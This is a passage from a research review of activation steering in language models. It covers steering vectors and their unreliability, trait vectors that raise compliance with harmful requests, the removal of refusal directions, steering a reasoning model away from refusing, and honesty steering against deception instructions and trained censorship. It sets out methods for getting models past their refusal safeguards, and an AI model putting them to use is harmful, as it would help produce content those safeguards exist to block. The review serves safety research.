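Jaca and colleagues measured sensitivity to small disturbances, and calling it "chaos" is an analogy. In a chaotic system, nearby states stay within a bounded region but separate exponentially on average, at a rate called the maximal Lyapunov exponent. Exponential curves fitted these jumps poorly, and Jaca and colleagues concede that they can't robustly estimate an overall exponent because tokens are discrete. They instead count the tokens before the first difference. Sensitive wording also doesn't imply uncontrollable behaviour, since two runs can differ in almost every sentence and still reach the same answer.

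### Reasoning in hidden states

Some experimental models pass a hidden state back as the next input instead of writing out their reasoning in words. This removes the jump from one token to another and makes them more like recurrent networks, although they still attend to earlier positions. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) compared two such designs, CODI and COCONUT, on 8,792 school mathematics problems. Both were versions of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and took six hidden steps per problem.

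CODI's steps stayed about the same length or shrank, while COCONUT's briefly grew longer partway through. Successive steps often pointed in opposing directions, but as with Anderson's measurement, this should be compared with a baseline near −0.5 rather than zero. Duraipandian and colleagues conclude that CODI is a "stable attractor" and COCONUT an "unstable expanding system".

Their main measure of stability doesn't support such strong terms. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each step's length to the previous step's length, which they call a surrogate for Lyapunov sensitivity. But it doesn't depend on whether neighbouring trajectories would approach this one or move away. Steps of length 4, 2 and 1 give −0.69 each time in either case. Six steps are also too few to show where a system settles.

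In a direct test, researchers added noise to the input and repeated the computation. At the two lower noise levels, trajectories that ended in wrong answers diverged more than those that ended in right ones. A model's sensitivity to noise might therefore help to show when its reasoning is going wrong, which would matter for the conditioning claim, but nobody used it to steer these models.

### Pushing a loop and seeing whether it returns

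An attractor should pull a system back after a disturbance. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) tested this by feeding gpt-4o-mini's text output back to it for 30 steps and injecting a passage partway through. Kaplanski sorted the texts into clusters by meaning and checked which cluster each run ended in.

When each output was added to a running transcript, two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, because the model samples its words at random. Adding about 40 tokens of text written to fit the conversation raised this rate to 50%, and it levelled off near 67%. Steering experiments that sample at random also need to compare unsteered runs with each other, or they will count ordinary variation as an effect of steering.

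Far fewer of the moves lasted. When the loop kept only the last 12,000 characters, about 16% of runs jumped to a new cluster and were still in it at the end. With the largest injection in that setting, 400 tokens, 36% jumped and finished outside their original cluster. When the loop kept its whole history, the share that jumped and finished outside their original cluster passed 50% at about 400 tokens and reached 75–80% by 1,500.

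Both cases used the same model. Much of the apparent pull back came from the rule for keeping text, which soon removed the injected passage from the shorter memory. Kaplanski states that the clusters are operational measurements, not proof of classical attractors inside the model. The experiment also intervened on text rather than activations, so it applies only to influence that passes through the text. A steered passage can keep influencing a model in this way for as long as it stays in the context.

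### Language models with a recurrent state

The closest test of the comparison comes from language models that do carry a fixed-size state from token to token, such as RWKV and Mamba. In Mamba, each layer updates its state s by

s(t) = A(t) s(t−1) + B(t) x(t)

where x(t) is the layer's input. A push made k tokens ago survives in that layer as the product of the last k matrices A applied to it. This is the counterpart of Jᵏ in the sentiment networks, except that the matrices depend on the text, so the same push may persist through one passage and fade in another. Sampled words still feed back as input, and the layers still differ.

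Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, expected the compressed state of RNNs to make them easier to steer. They applied the contrastive vectors of Panickssery and colleagues to seven behaviours, including corrigibility and refusal, using multiple-choice questions. They compared Mamba 2.8b with BTLM-3b, a transformer trained on the same data, and RWKV-v5 7b with Llama 2 7B.

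Ordinary activation steering worked, but no better than in the transformers. Even at the most responsive layer, it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. It barely changed several behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. Steering had less effect on some behaviours in RWKV than in Llama 2, but its effect was more consistent across layers.

Paulo and colleagues also computed a difference in means from the recurrent state itself and added it to the state, which changed behaviour too. Steering the activations and the state together usually had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but smaller than the sum of their separate effects. They suggest that activation steering already changes the state, so steering the state as well adds less.

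They then added a state vector only once, just before RWKV's response. With a vector made from "Use French" minus "Write in English", the model wrote a story in French about a dog. Adding a vector once can apparently affect a whole answer, though this was an example and not a measured success rate. It also doesn't show that the vector's effect persisted in the state, because the first French words would have kept the model in French anyway. Replaying those words in an unsteered run would show whether they are enough to do so.

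These results come from small 2024 models, and later work has looked more closely at where to intervene. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports an average benchmark gain of 8.27% from steering selected groups of activations in seven models of Mamba's general type. In a comparison on instruction following, steering the selected group at layer 20 preserved the model's accuracy, while the same intervention at other layers reduced it.

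Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, examined what the recurrent state stores in three generations of Mamba. They had Mamba-2 complete a sentence about what lies across the northern border of the US state with the Space Needle. "Seattle", which the prompt never mentions, was readable in the recurrent state from the word "Needle" to the end. In the ordinary activations, it stopped being readable during the words "its northern border" and became readable again at the last token.

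They also replaced one concept with another. With a and b as unit vectors for the old and new concepts, the edit was

s' = s + |s · a| (b − a)

so its strength depended on how strongly the current state expressed the old concept. When they edited the activations and the recurrent state of Mamba-2 together, the new concept appeared among the five most probable next words in 333 of 335 trials. An earlier method managed 114, but the two made edits of different sizes, so the comparison doesn't show that adapting to the state was what helped.

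Getting the models to use the new concept was much harder. For example, if a question asks for the language of a country it doesn't name, an edit that changes the country from Brazil to Mexico should change the answer from Portuguese to Spanish. The models often named the new concept instead of answering the question. On Mamba-3, editing only the recurrent state produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, and editing the activations as well produced it in none.

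## Fixed steering vectors: reliability and side effects

A fixed vector can fail to produce the intended behaviour on some inputs, or produce it but also change something else.

### How often a fixed vector works

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024) found that the same vector worked well on some inputs and badly on others, and that vectors for several concepts stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt. How well steering worked depended mostly on the dataset and much less on the model. This suggests that some behaviours are harder to steer than others, but does not explain why.

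Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of this unreliability in the activations used to compute the vectors. The experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets of two-option questions, where each dataset covers one behaviour. In a question from the dataset on preference for immediate rewards, the model chooses between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. For each behaviour, Braun followed the method of Panickssery and colleagues, computing the steering vector as a difference in mean activations at layer 13 from 250 pairs, and tested it on 500 other questions.

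The outcome is a difference in logits, the scores that a model gives to tokens before it converts them into probabilities. If y⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour and y⁻ is the other answer, the effect of steering on one question is

[logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)] with steering − [logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)] without steering

An effect of 1 multiplies the odds of y⁺ over y⁻ by about 2.7. A negative effect means steering made the intended answer less likely.

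Steering had a positive average effect across behaviours, but it moved the model the wrong way on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. For the six behaviours that responded best, the average effect was between 2.12 and 3.15 (multiplying the odds by about 8 to 23), but steering still moved the model the wrong way on between 9.5% and 22.5% of questions. For the six that responded worst, it did so on around half.

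These shares count every decrease, however small, so many of the affected questions may have kept the same answer. But they show that the problem starts at the first token, since the model answered with a single token and had no chance to drift back or reason its way out of the steering's effect.

### Why the average can point the wrong way

Suppose a researcher computes a steering vector from three questions, and the activations differ only along one axis. On the first two questions, the activation for the intended answer lies 3 units above the activation for the other answer. On the third, it lies 1 unit below. The vector is the mean of the differences +3, +3 and −1, which is +1.67. Adding it moves all three activations up, which is the right direction for the first two questions but the wrong direction for the third.

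Collecting more data wouldn't help if one in three questions resembled the third one, because the mean would stay at +1.67. For most behaviours, Braun's vector from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector from 500 pairs, so noise in the average probably doesn't explain the failures.

Braun's first predictor of reliability is directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector. In the example, the cosines are 1, 1 and −1, which average 0.33. Across the 36 behaviours, those with higher agreement tended to have larger effects and fewer questions on which steering shifted the answer the wrong way. Disagreement also shortens the vector, because opposed differences partly cancel. The three differences have an average length of 2.33, but their mean has a length of 1.67.

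The second predictor is how well the vector separates the two classes of activations. Braun projects every activation onto the line through the two class means and computes

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(variance⁺ + variance⁻))

which is the distance between the means in units of the typical spread. A higher d′ also went with larger effects and fewer reversals.

The two predictors, agreement and d′, tend to rise and fall together, but agreement can be high when d′ is low. Suppose the activations for the other answer lie at 0, 4 and 8, and the paired activations for the intended answer lie at 1, 5 and 9. Every difference is +1, so agreement is perfect, but the classes overlap heavily and d′ is only 0.31. If the model shows the behaviour whenever its activation is above 4.5, adding 1 moves every activation in the right direction but changes the answer only for the one at 4. The same push is too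 weak for the activation at 0 and unnecessary for the one at 8.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction approximates the behaviour poorly. The correlations fit that explanation, but they come from one 2023 model and do not establish the cause. As further support, two standard classifiers found other directions for the badly steered behaviours, along which the classes barely overlapped or did not overlap at all. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Braun fitted and examined the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations, each with 4,096 dimensions. With that many dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points, even if their labels are random.

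### Changing the training prompts

A vector might be unreliable because its training prompts evoke the behaviour weakly, so Braun compared seven kinds of prompt. Some told the model to show or avoid the behaviour, or gave five worked examples. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports the same comparison. All seven kinds worked on average, and none was clearly best. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of questions, depending on the kind of prompt.

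Pairs of vectors for the same behaviour, made from different kinds of prompt, had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Some pairs were almost perpendicular and still worked about equally well, so it is misleading to speak of "the" direction for a behaviour.

Adding instructions to the prompts made the activation differences within a dataset agree much more closely, but didn't make steering more reliable. Every pair then contains a similar contrast between instructions, which may produce agreement regardless of how the model represents the behaviour. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing behaviours under one kind of prompt, but rewriting the prompts to increase it may not make steering more reliable.

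Vectors from different prompts tended to fail on the same behaviours but not always on the same questions. For some kinds of prompt, the effects on individual questions were negatively correlated, so one vector tended to work where another failed. Some failures must therefore depend on the combination of vector and question, not on the question alone.

### Trait vectors that change refusal

A vector can also have its intended effect but change other behaviour too. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) measured how often six chat models complied with harmful requests while steered towards traits with no obvious connection to refusal. The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had 3 to 32 billion parameters. The vectors were again differences in means from multiple-choice pairs.

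At the extremes, steering raised the compliance rate by 57 percentage points or lowered it by 50. The changes were usually below 15 points when the harmful request stood alone and often above 30 points when it came with adversarial text. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally raised compliance. More surprisingly, a vector for coordinating with other AI systems lowered it.

Li and colleagues explain the pattern by geometry. They compute a refusal direction r as the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. For each trait vector v, they then compare its cosine with r to the change in compliance per unit of steering strength:

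[rate at 1.5 − rate at −1.5] / 3

In the five models with 7 billion or more parameters, the cosine accounted for 85% to 91% of the variance in this slope. Compliance rose when vectors pointed away from r and fell when they pointed along it. The relation was steeper in larger models. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, a cosine of −0.1 corresponds to about 19 extra points of compliance per unit of strength. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the cosine explained almost none of the variance. Each regression has only one data point per trait vector and uses the adversarial condition with the clearest effects, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the consistent direction of the relation.

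The same pattern held for harmless requests. A vector for self-awareness, which points away from r, reduced mistaken refusals, while a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which points along r, sharply increased them. Fewer harmful answers under a steering vector can therefore mean that the model has become less willing to answer requests in general.

### Removing the refusal direction is not enough

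If the overlap with r causes the harm, subtracting it should remove the harm. With r scaled to length 1, the corrected vector is

v − (v · r) r

which is perpendicular to r. Li and colleagues found that this reduced the average change in compliance by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models and 11% in the smallest. The overlap with r predicts which vectors are harmful, yet most of the harm remains when the overlap is gone.

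One of their two explanations is that refusal may depend on several directions, including r. Suppose a steering vector is v = (4, −1, −3), where the first entry carries the trait, the second lies along r, and the third lies along another direction the model uses for refusal. Subtracting the component along r gives (4, 0, −3), which leaves most of the damage. If vectors with a large second entry usually have a large third entry too, the second entry still predicts the damage well.

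Later layers may also recreate the component that the researcher removed. Similarly, in the two-unit recurrent network, a push perpendicular to the line still led to a shift along it.

### Learning what to remove

Two of the same researchers returned to the problem in August 2026. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, replace r with a direction b that they learn for the purpose, and subtract the vector's component along b. The training has one goal and two limits:

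- On harmful requests, the steered model should give refusal words at least as much probability as the unsteered model does.
- On prompts about the trait, its output should stay close to that of the model steered with the original vector.
- On harmless requests, refusal words should not become more likely.

The method combines the three as

L(safety) + λ₁[L(trait) − ε₁] + λ₂[L(false refusal) − ε₂]

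where each L measures how badly the corrected vector does on one of the three points, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the tolerated amounts. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ rise while a limit is violated and fall while it is met, so nobody has to choose them by hand. The model's own weights do not change.

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness on three models, using plain harmful requests and six kinds of adversarial prompt. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the models complied with at a steering strength of 1. "Worst" is the highest rate for any combination of trait and prompt condition.

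| | Qwen2.5 7B, mean | Qwen2.5 7B, worst | Qwen2.5 14B, mean | Qwen2.5 14B, worst | Llama 3.1 8B, mean | Llama 3.1 8B, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 43.5 | 9.0 | 20.6 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 63.5 | 26.8 | 59.5 | 12.5 | 51.2 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 61.4 | 18.8 | 35.9 | 10.8 | 51.4 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 29.5 | 7.5 | 20.3 | 2.3 | 8.3 |

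Removing the refusal direction helped noticeably in only one model. On Llama, it left the worst-case rate unchanged, while removing the learned direction, b, cut that rate from 51.2% to 8.3%. The result also held for three kinds of adversarial prompt not used in training, which is good evidence that b captures more than the weaknesses it was fitted to.

The corrected vectors mostly preserved the traits, keeping on average 105% of the original effect on Qwen 7B, 88% on Qwen 14B and 113% on Llama. The general form of the method rescales what is left of the vector to its original length, which might explain some of the figures above 100%. Mistaken refusals hardly changed on ordinary instructions, but on harmless requests that sound harmful they rose by up to about 4 points relative to the original vector.

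The title calls the safety cost "separable", but the experiments support that claim only when the procedure for removing the harmful part of a vector keeps checking what else it removes. When Li and Kasneci dropped both limits for the corrigibility vector on Llama, compliance with harmful requests fell slightly further, but mistaken refusals rose by 50 points and the trait score fell to 4.15 points below the unsteered model's on a ten-point scale. With both limits, the corrected vector had raised that score by 1.75 points. Removing two directions instead of one from a power-seeking vector improved safety a little more but reduced the trait effect by over half.

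The procedure also does more than remove the harmful part of a vector, which should only return compliance to the unsteered rate. On Qwen 7B, mean compliance fell from 24.5% without steering to 15.7%, which is expected because the training goal rewards extra refusal. In one adversarial condition on that model, the corrected vector lowered compliance by 19 points at a strength of +1 and by 32 points at −1. A simple push along a refusal axis would have opposite effects at opposite signs, so the geometric account is incomplete.

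### Steering for honesty

Honesty is a useful second case because it may require the model to keep disclosing things over several sentences, while refusal usually shows in the first few words of an answer. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B a role and a failure it had supposedly committed, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. A user then asked about the failure, and the system prompt instructed the model either to report it truthfully or to deflect.

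They compared a fixed vector with two methods that first measure the activation's position ρ along the honesty direction, separately at each token. Both leave the token alone if ρ is above a boundary m, which a classifier sets from honest and dishonest answers. Below m, the first method moves the activation to a target position s. The second pushes it by 2α(m − ρ), which for α = 1 reflects it across the boundary. With m = 5, s = 9 and a fixed push of 4, the results would be:

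| Position before steering | Fixed push | Move to target | Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| 4.8 | 8.8 | 9 | 5.2 |
| 7 | 11 | 7 | 7 |

Another language model scored the honesty of the answers from 0 to 100. The average was 93 under the truthful prompt and 24 under the deceptive one. Steering under the deceptive prompt raised the average to 75 with the fixed vector, 77 with the target method and 62 with reflection. Measuring the state therefore made little difference to the honesty scores.

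The methods differed more in their side effects. The fixed vector lowered scores on all three benchmarks of general ability and caused the most repetition in long conversations. Reflection preserved ability best and caused the least repetition. The target method also preserved ability on a second model, Qwen3.6 27B, but not on Llama when steering for honesty. In that case, many activations from neutral text lay near or below the boundary, so the method also steered text unrelated to lying.

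None of the methods simply restored a normal honest state. The best fixed push was four times the average gap between honest and dishonest answers, and the best target lay 36 standard deviations above the honest average. (The averages are over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens.)

Which tokens were steered mattered more than which method was used. Those scores come from steering every token, including the prompt. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens that the model generated, honesty reached just 38 to 42. Compassion towards distressed users, a second behaviour, dropped less, from between 71 and 78 to 62. The prompt in the honesty test instructed the model to deceive, so much of the benefit may come from changing how the model processes that instruction. Correcting the answer token by token, which is closer to what the path claim describes, recovered much less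 honesty.

The honesty direction carried over to other situations. On MASK, an honesty benchmark, the target method raised Llama's score from 53.6% to 81.2%, and reflection raised it to 75.5%. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice had lowered another copy of the model to 46.2%, and the target method raised it to 79.4% using the direction from the original model. Spreading a fixed intervention across layers can also make it more effective. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), a preset schedule for doing this beat both no steering and single-layer steering on MASK in six of seven models.

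### Honesty compared with prompting and training

Outperforming an unsteered model matters little if adding a sentence to the prompt or training the model further would work better. Herbster and colleagues acknowledge that a 2025 Anthropic evaluation found steering for honesty weak and fine-tuning stronger. They report cutting dishonesty on MASK by 60%, against 15% in the Anthropic work, and attribute much of the gap to better training data and a better choice of layer. But the two figures come from separate studies, and Herbster and colleagues did not test prompting or fine-tuning alongside their own method.

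*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) compared them side by side. It used two Qwen3 models that their developer had trained to evade questions or answer falsely on topics politically sensitive in China. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they must encode at least some of the suppressed facts. The researchers asked 90 questions and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts.

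Their steering vector was the difference between mean activations under instructions to be truthful and under instructions to answer falsely. They chose its layer and strength on 10 separate questions. The alternatives included a system prompt demanding honesty, 16 examples of truthful answers in the context, and fine-tuning on honesty data unrelated to the censored topics. The examples and the fine-tuning were among the most reliable methods and steering was not, but no method eliminated false answers. In the smaller model, fine-tuning raised the share of facts revealed across ten answers from 26% to 73%.

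Some of this advantage may have little to do with honesty. Unrelated chat examples in the context also helped, as did fine-tuning on ordinary chat data, which suggests that both methods work partly by disrupting the trained censorship. Even so, both elicited true answers better than the fixed vector did. AxBench, a broader comparison of steering methods, also found that prompting worked better than fixed vectors. Casademunt and colleagues did not test vectors that respond to the model's state, so their result isn't evidence against such vectors.

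### Which failures depend on the model's state

Errors in steering strength are the easiest to fix by measuring the state. In the example with activations at 0, 4 and 8, a method that measures the position can push the first activation further and leave the last one alone. The honesty experiments are consistent with this, since reflection lost some honesty but avoided most of the repetition and loss of ability. Herbster and colleagues did not compare reflection with equally large corrections at random tokens, so part of the benefit may come from steering less.

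A controller that measures position on the steering axis cannot correct errors of direction. For the question whose difference was −1, the activation for the intended answer lies lower on the axis, but the controller would register the current activation as too low and push it up. Measuring more often would repeat the mistake. A trigger that switched steering off for such questions would prevent the harm but leave the behaviour unsteered. These errors come from using one direction for a behaviour that the model represents in several ways or along a curve.

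Side effects on refusal fall between the two. A trigger could turn off a trait vector for harmful requests if it reliably detected them, including disguised ones. Li and Kasneci got most of the benefit without a trigger by correcting the vector before use and adding it at every token as usual, so a better fixed vector may be enough for this failure.

Braun's results with seven kinds of prompt give the strongest reason to condition the direction itself on the input. Vectors for the same behaviour sometimes succeeded on different questions, so choosing a vector for each question could work better than using any one of them alone. This would require a signal, available before the model answers, that predicts which vector will work. Braun's two predictors can't provide that signal because they describe whole datasets rather than individual questions.

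## Refusal in a model that reasons before it answers

The trait vectors above weakened refusal by accident, but researchers have also steered refusal on purpose, and in chat models a single direction works well. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the direction as the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. When they erased this direction from the activations, the models complied with harmful requests they had previously refused, which shows that the models need it to refuse. Adding the direction was enough to make the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

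Arditi and colleagues call this an existence proof. They leave open what the direction represents, which could be refusal itself or something like danger. Later work supports the finding but not the idea that the direction is unique. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that one direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests in two chat models, but several different directions worked about equally well. When the models were instructed to refuse everything, their refusals of harmless requests were harder to control, and even five directions together did not capture them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The directions differed, but steering along them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing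 harmless ones.

A chat model that answers immediately has to decide whether to refuse before it writes its first word. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, during which it could make that decision, or reinforce or reverse one it had already made.

### Keeping, removing and rewriting the reasoning

To separate these possibilities, Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its much larger R1. They used a difference-in-means vector to steer the model away from refusal on 100 harmful requests, all of which it refused without steering. They computed one version of the vector from activations at the end of the request and another from those at the end of the reasoning.

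| Reasoning | Vector applied for the answer | Complied, out of 100 | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0 | 0–4 |
| Original | From end of request | 39 | 30–49 |
| Original | From end of reasoning | 43 | 34–53 |
| Removed | From end of request | 70 | 60–78 |
| Rewritten under steering | From end of request | 94 | 88–97 |
| Rewritten under steering, then reused | None | 48 | 38–58 |

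The intervals treat the 100 requests as a random sample. The steered rates are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of several settings, and the intervals do not correct for this.

The results for the two vectors, 39% and 43%, are too close to distinguish. Even if every request that flipped with the first vector also flipped with the second, the four additional flips would be weak evidence that the vectors differ, since four differences would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

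### What each comparison isolates

Under steering, compliance was 39% with the original reasoning text and 94% with the new text. The requests and the vector were the same in both conditions, so the new text accounts for the extra 55 points. In the reuse condition, which applied no steering, replacing the original reasoning with reasoning written under steering raised compliance from 0% to 48%.

The vector also has an effect that doesn't pass through the text. It raised compliance by 39 points with the original reasoning and by 46 points with the rewritten reasoning. Of the total effect of 94 points, the text therefore accounts for 48 or 55, depending on which change comes first. This is good support for the mediation claim, although a little under half of the effect takes another route. (The paper's abstract describes the 48% as a share of the steering effect, but it is a compliance rate.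 As a share of the effect it would be 48/94, or 51%.)

The two routes together also produce more compliance than they would if they acted independently on each request. In that case, the model would refuse 61% of requests with the vector alone and still refuse 52% of those once the text was added, giving 68% compliance instead of the observed 94%. Either the two routes flip mostly different requests or each makes the other more effective, and telling which would require results for individual requests.

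Removing the reasoning raised compliance under steering from 39% to 70%, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the original reasoning reinforces refusal. They did not measure compliance with the reasoning removed and no steering. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this condition on the same model with 310 other harmful requests. With empty reasoning, 99.7% of the model's answers were safe, compared with 46.6% when it reasoned as usual. Removing the reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain the 70% compliance on its own, without the steering vector.

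The two studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning makes this model safer, probably because they used different requests. Yang and colleagues used only requests that the model refused, so the original reasoning always ended in refusal, whereas much of the reasoning in the other study ended in compliance. If so, the effect of reasoning depends on its content, and replacing it with neutral text of the same length would test this better than removing it. This dependence also limits a defence that Yang and colleagues propose, suppressing the reasoning when the activations indicate refusal. Doing so could stop harmful reasoning from overriding a refusal, but in their experiment it made the steered model more compliant.

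### How firm the numbers are

The baseline of 0% depends on the setup. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, which Yang and colleagues also used. Both groups used greedy decoding, but Kim and colleagues compressed the model's weights to 4 bits. One automatic classifier rated only 67% of the unsteered answers safe, and another rated only 75% safe.

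If such a small change can turn refusals into compliance, any disturbance that makes the model write new reasoning might do the same. The experiment did not test a random vector of the same size, which would show how much of the 94% comes from the refusal direction in particular. Greedy decoding adds to the uncertainty because it gives one answer per request, so a request the model would refuse 55% of the time counts as a full refusal.

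The classifier is another source of error. Yang and colleagues used Llama Guard, a model trained to flag harmful content, and checked it against 50 answers that they labelled by hand. It recognised 84% of refusals and 88% of compliant answers. If those error rates had held exactly in the main experiment, every measured compliance rate would have been between 16% and 88%, but the experiment produced rates of 0% and 94%. The error rates must have been different there, so the rates from the 50 answers can't be used to correct the results. Some answers are also hard to classify. One that the paper prints as an example of compliance describes the request as illegal and ends by recommending defensive work instead.

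In both printed examples where steering flipped the answer without changing the original reasoning, that reasoning explores the request at length before legal and ethical doubts appear. If this is typical, the 39% may be mostly requests where the original reasoning was mixed, and the vector's direct effect would be smaller against reasoning that clearly supports refusal. Two examples can't settle this, but human ratings of the original reasoning could.

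### Which part of the reasoning matters

Yang and colleagues replaced whole chains of thought and did not test which sentences mattered. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi tested this without steering in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025). They gave four reasoning models 1,946 requests, some clearly harmful and some borderline. Each model wrote five chains of thought for each request and five answers from each chain. In all four models, answers to the same request varied much less when they followed the same chain. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation among answers from the same chain was 0.003 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1.

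They then selected requests for which the outcome depended heavily on the chain of thought, cut the chain after each sentence and let the model continue ten times from each cut. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome was often settled after the first sentence. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98 over 15 continuations each. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome was settled gradually.

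In the 8B model, much of steering's effect may therefore come from changing the first sentence, with the rest of the reasoning following from it. If so, correcting unsafe reasoning early should also be effective. But this holds only for requests that Yamaguchi and colleagues selected because the reasoning mattered, and the contrast with GPT-OSS-20B suggests that it may not hold for models trained differently. They also found that erasing a refusal direction increased compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in chat models. Erasing the direction also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tasks by 5% to 30%.

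Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, seem to place the decision at the end of the reasoning instead. They trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from activations and applied it at every token. In several models with weak safety training, including the same 8B model, the classifier's refusal score stayed high during the reasoning and dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Cutting the reasoning short made refusal more likely.

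The classifier may partly detect whether the model has recognised the request as harmful, which would reconcile these findings. A model can recognise harm without refusing. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a small study of medical requests, found signs of concern while the model was still reading 11 of 14 requests that it later refused, and none in 20 harmless ones. The same signs appeared for unsafe requests that it went on to answer, but no refusal formed for those. The first sentence could therefore determine whether the model refuses, while its recognition of harm stays detectable until the answer begins. For the conditioning claim, this would mean that a trigger based on recognised harm could detect a dangerous request but not predict whether the model is about to comply.

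### Whether the reasoning decides or only justifies

Another possible explanation for the 94% is that the vector settles the decision before any reasoning, and the model then writes reasoning to fit it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found evidence for something like this in a different decision, whether to call an external tool. Using activations recorded before the first word of reasoning, a linear classifier ranked a case that would end in a tool call above one that wouldn't more than 90% of the time.

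They then steered two models with a fixed difference-in-means vector. At the strongest setting on one benchmark, steering Qwen3-4B towards tool use changed 62% of its decisions when it reasoned first and 29% when it did not. A vector from an unrelated task changed none. The model often made up a justification in its reasoning. Once, when a user asked for a song and the only available tool set the volume, the steered model reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Two language models judged the 62 decisions that changed when the model reasoned first, and agreed on how to classify 58. In 53 of those, they found that the model had invented facts, settings or user wishes in its reasoning.

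The higher rate with reasoning fits mediation, but it could also arise because reasoning gives the vector more tokens to act on. The reuse condition of Yang and colleagues avoids this problem because no vector acts on the model when it reads the rewritten reasoning. The model still complies 48% of the time. The reasoning may have begun as a justification for a decision that the vector had already caused, but once written it influences the answer on its own. That influence is enough for mediation, even if the reasoning doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its decision.

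### A fixed vector was enough

Yang and colleagues used fixed steering throughout and still reversed 94 of 100 refusals. For this behaviour in this model, that counts against the path claim, which holds that control requires following the trajectory. They did not test the conditioning claim, because their steering vector never depended on the model's state.

The experiment doesn't show that brief steering would be enough either, because the vector acted at every token. A direct test would steer a model towards refusal only during its first sentence. The sentence-by-sentence results suggest that the effect would often last until the answer in the distilled 8B model, but they give less reason to expect this in GPT-OSS-20B, where later sentences still change the outcome.

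## A large model that recovers while it is being steered

In the refusal experiments, the text the model wrote under steering mostly carried the vector's effect through to the answer. Such text can also counteract the vector. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) report that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes starts an answer on the wrong subject, writes something like "wait, that's not right" and returns to the question, even though the vector still acts on every new token.

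### Provoking a restart

The researchers gave five models 38 prompts asking for explanations, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet. While a model answered, they added a vector for an unrelated concept at every token. The vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns many thousands of directions, called features, and breaks each activation down into a few of them. The researchers left out features that were already active in normal answers to the prompt. They also left out features with abstract labels, because a drift towards Hawaiian tourism is easier to recognise as off topic than a drift towards diplomacy.

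Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response into attempts and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. It counted a new attempt only where the steered model explicitly started over. In one response, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while it was being steered with a vector for body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0. The second scored 75 and included a stray reference to Snell's law of optics.

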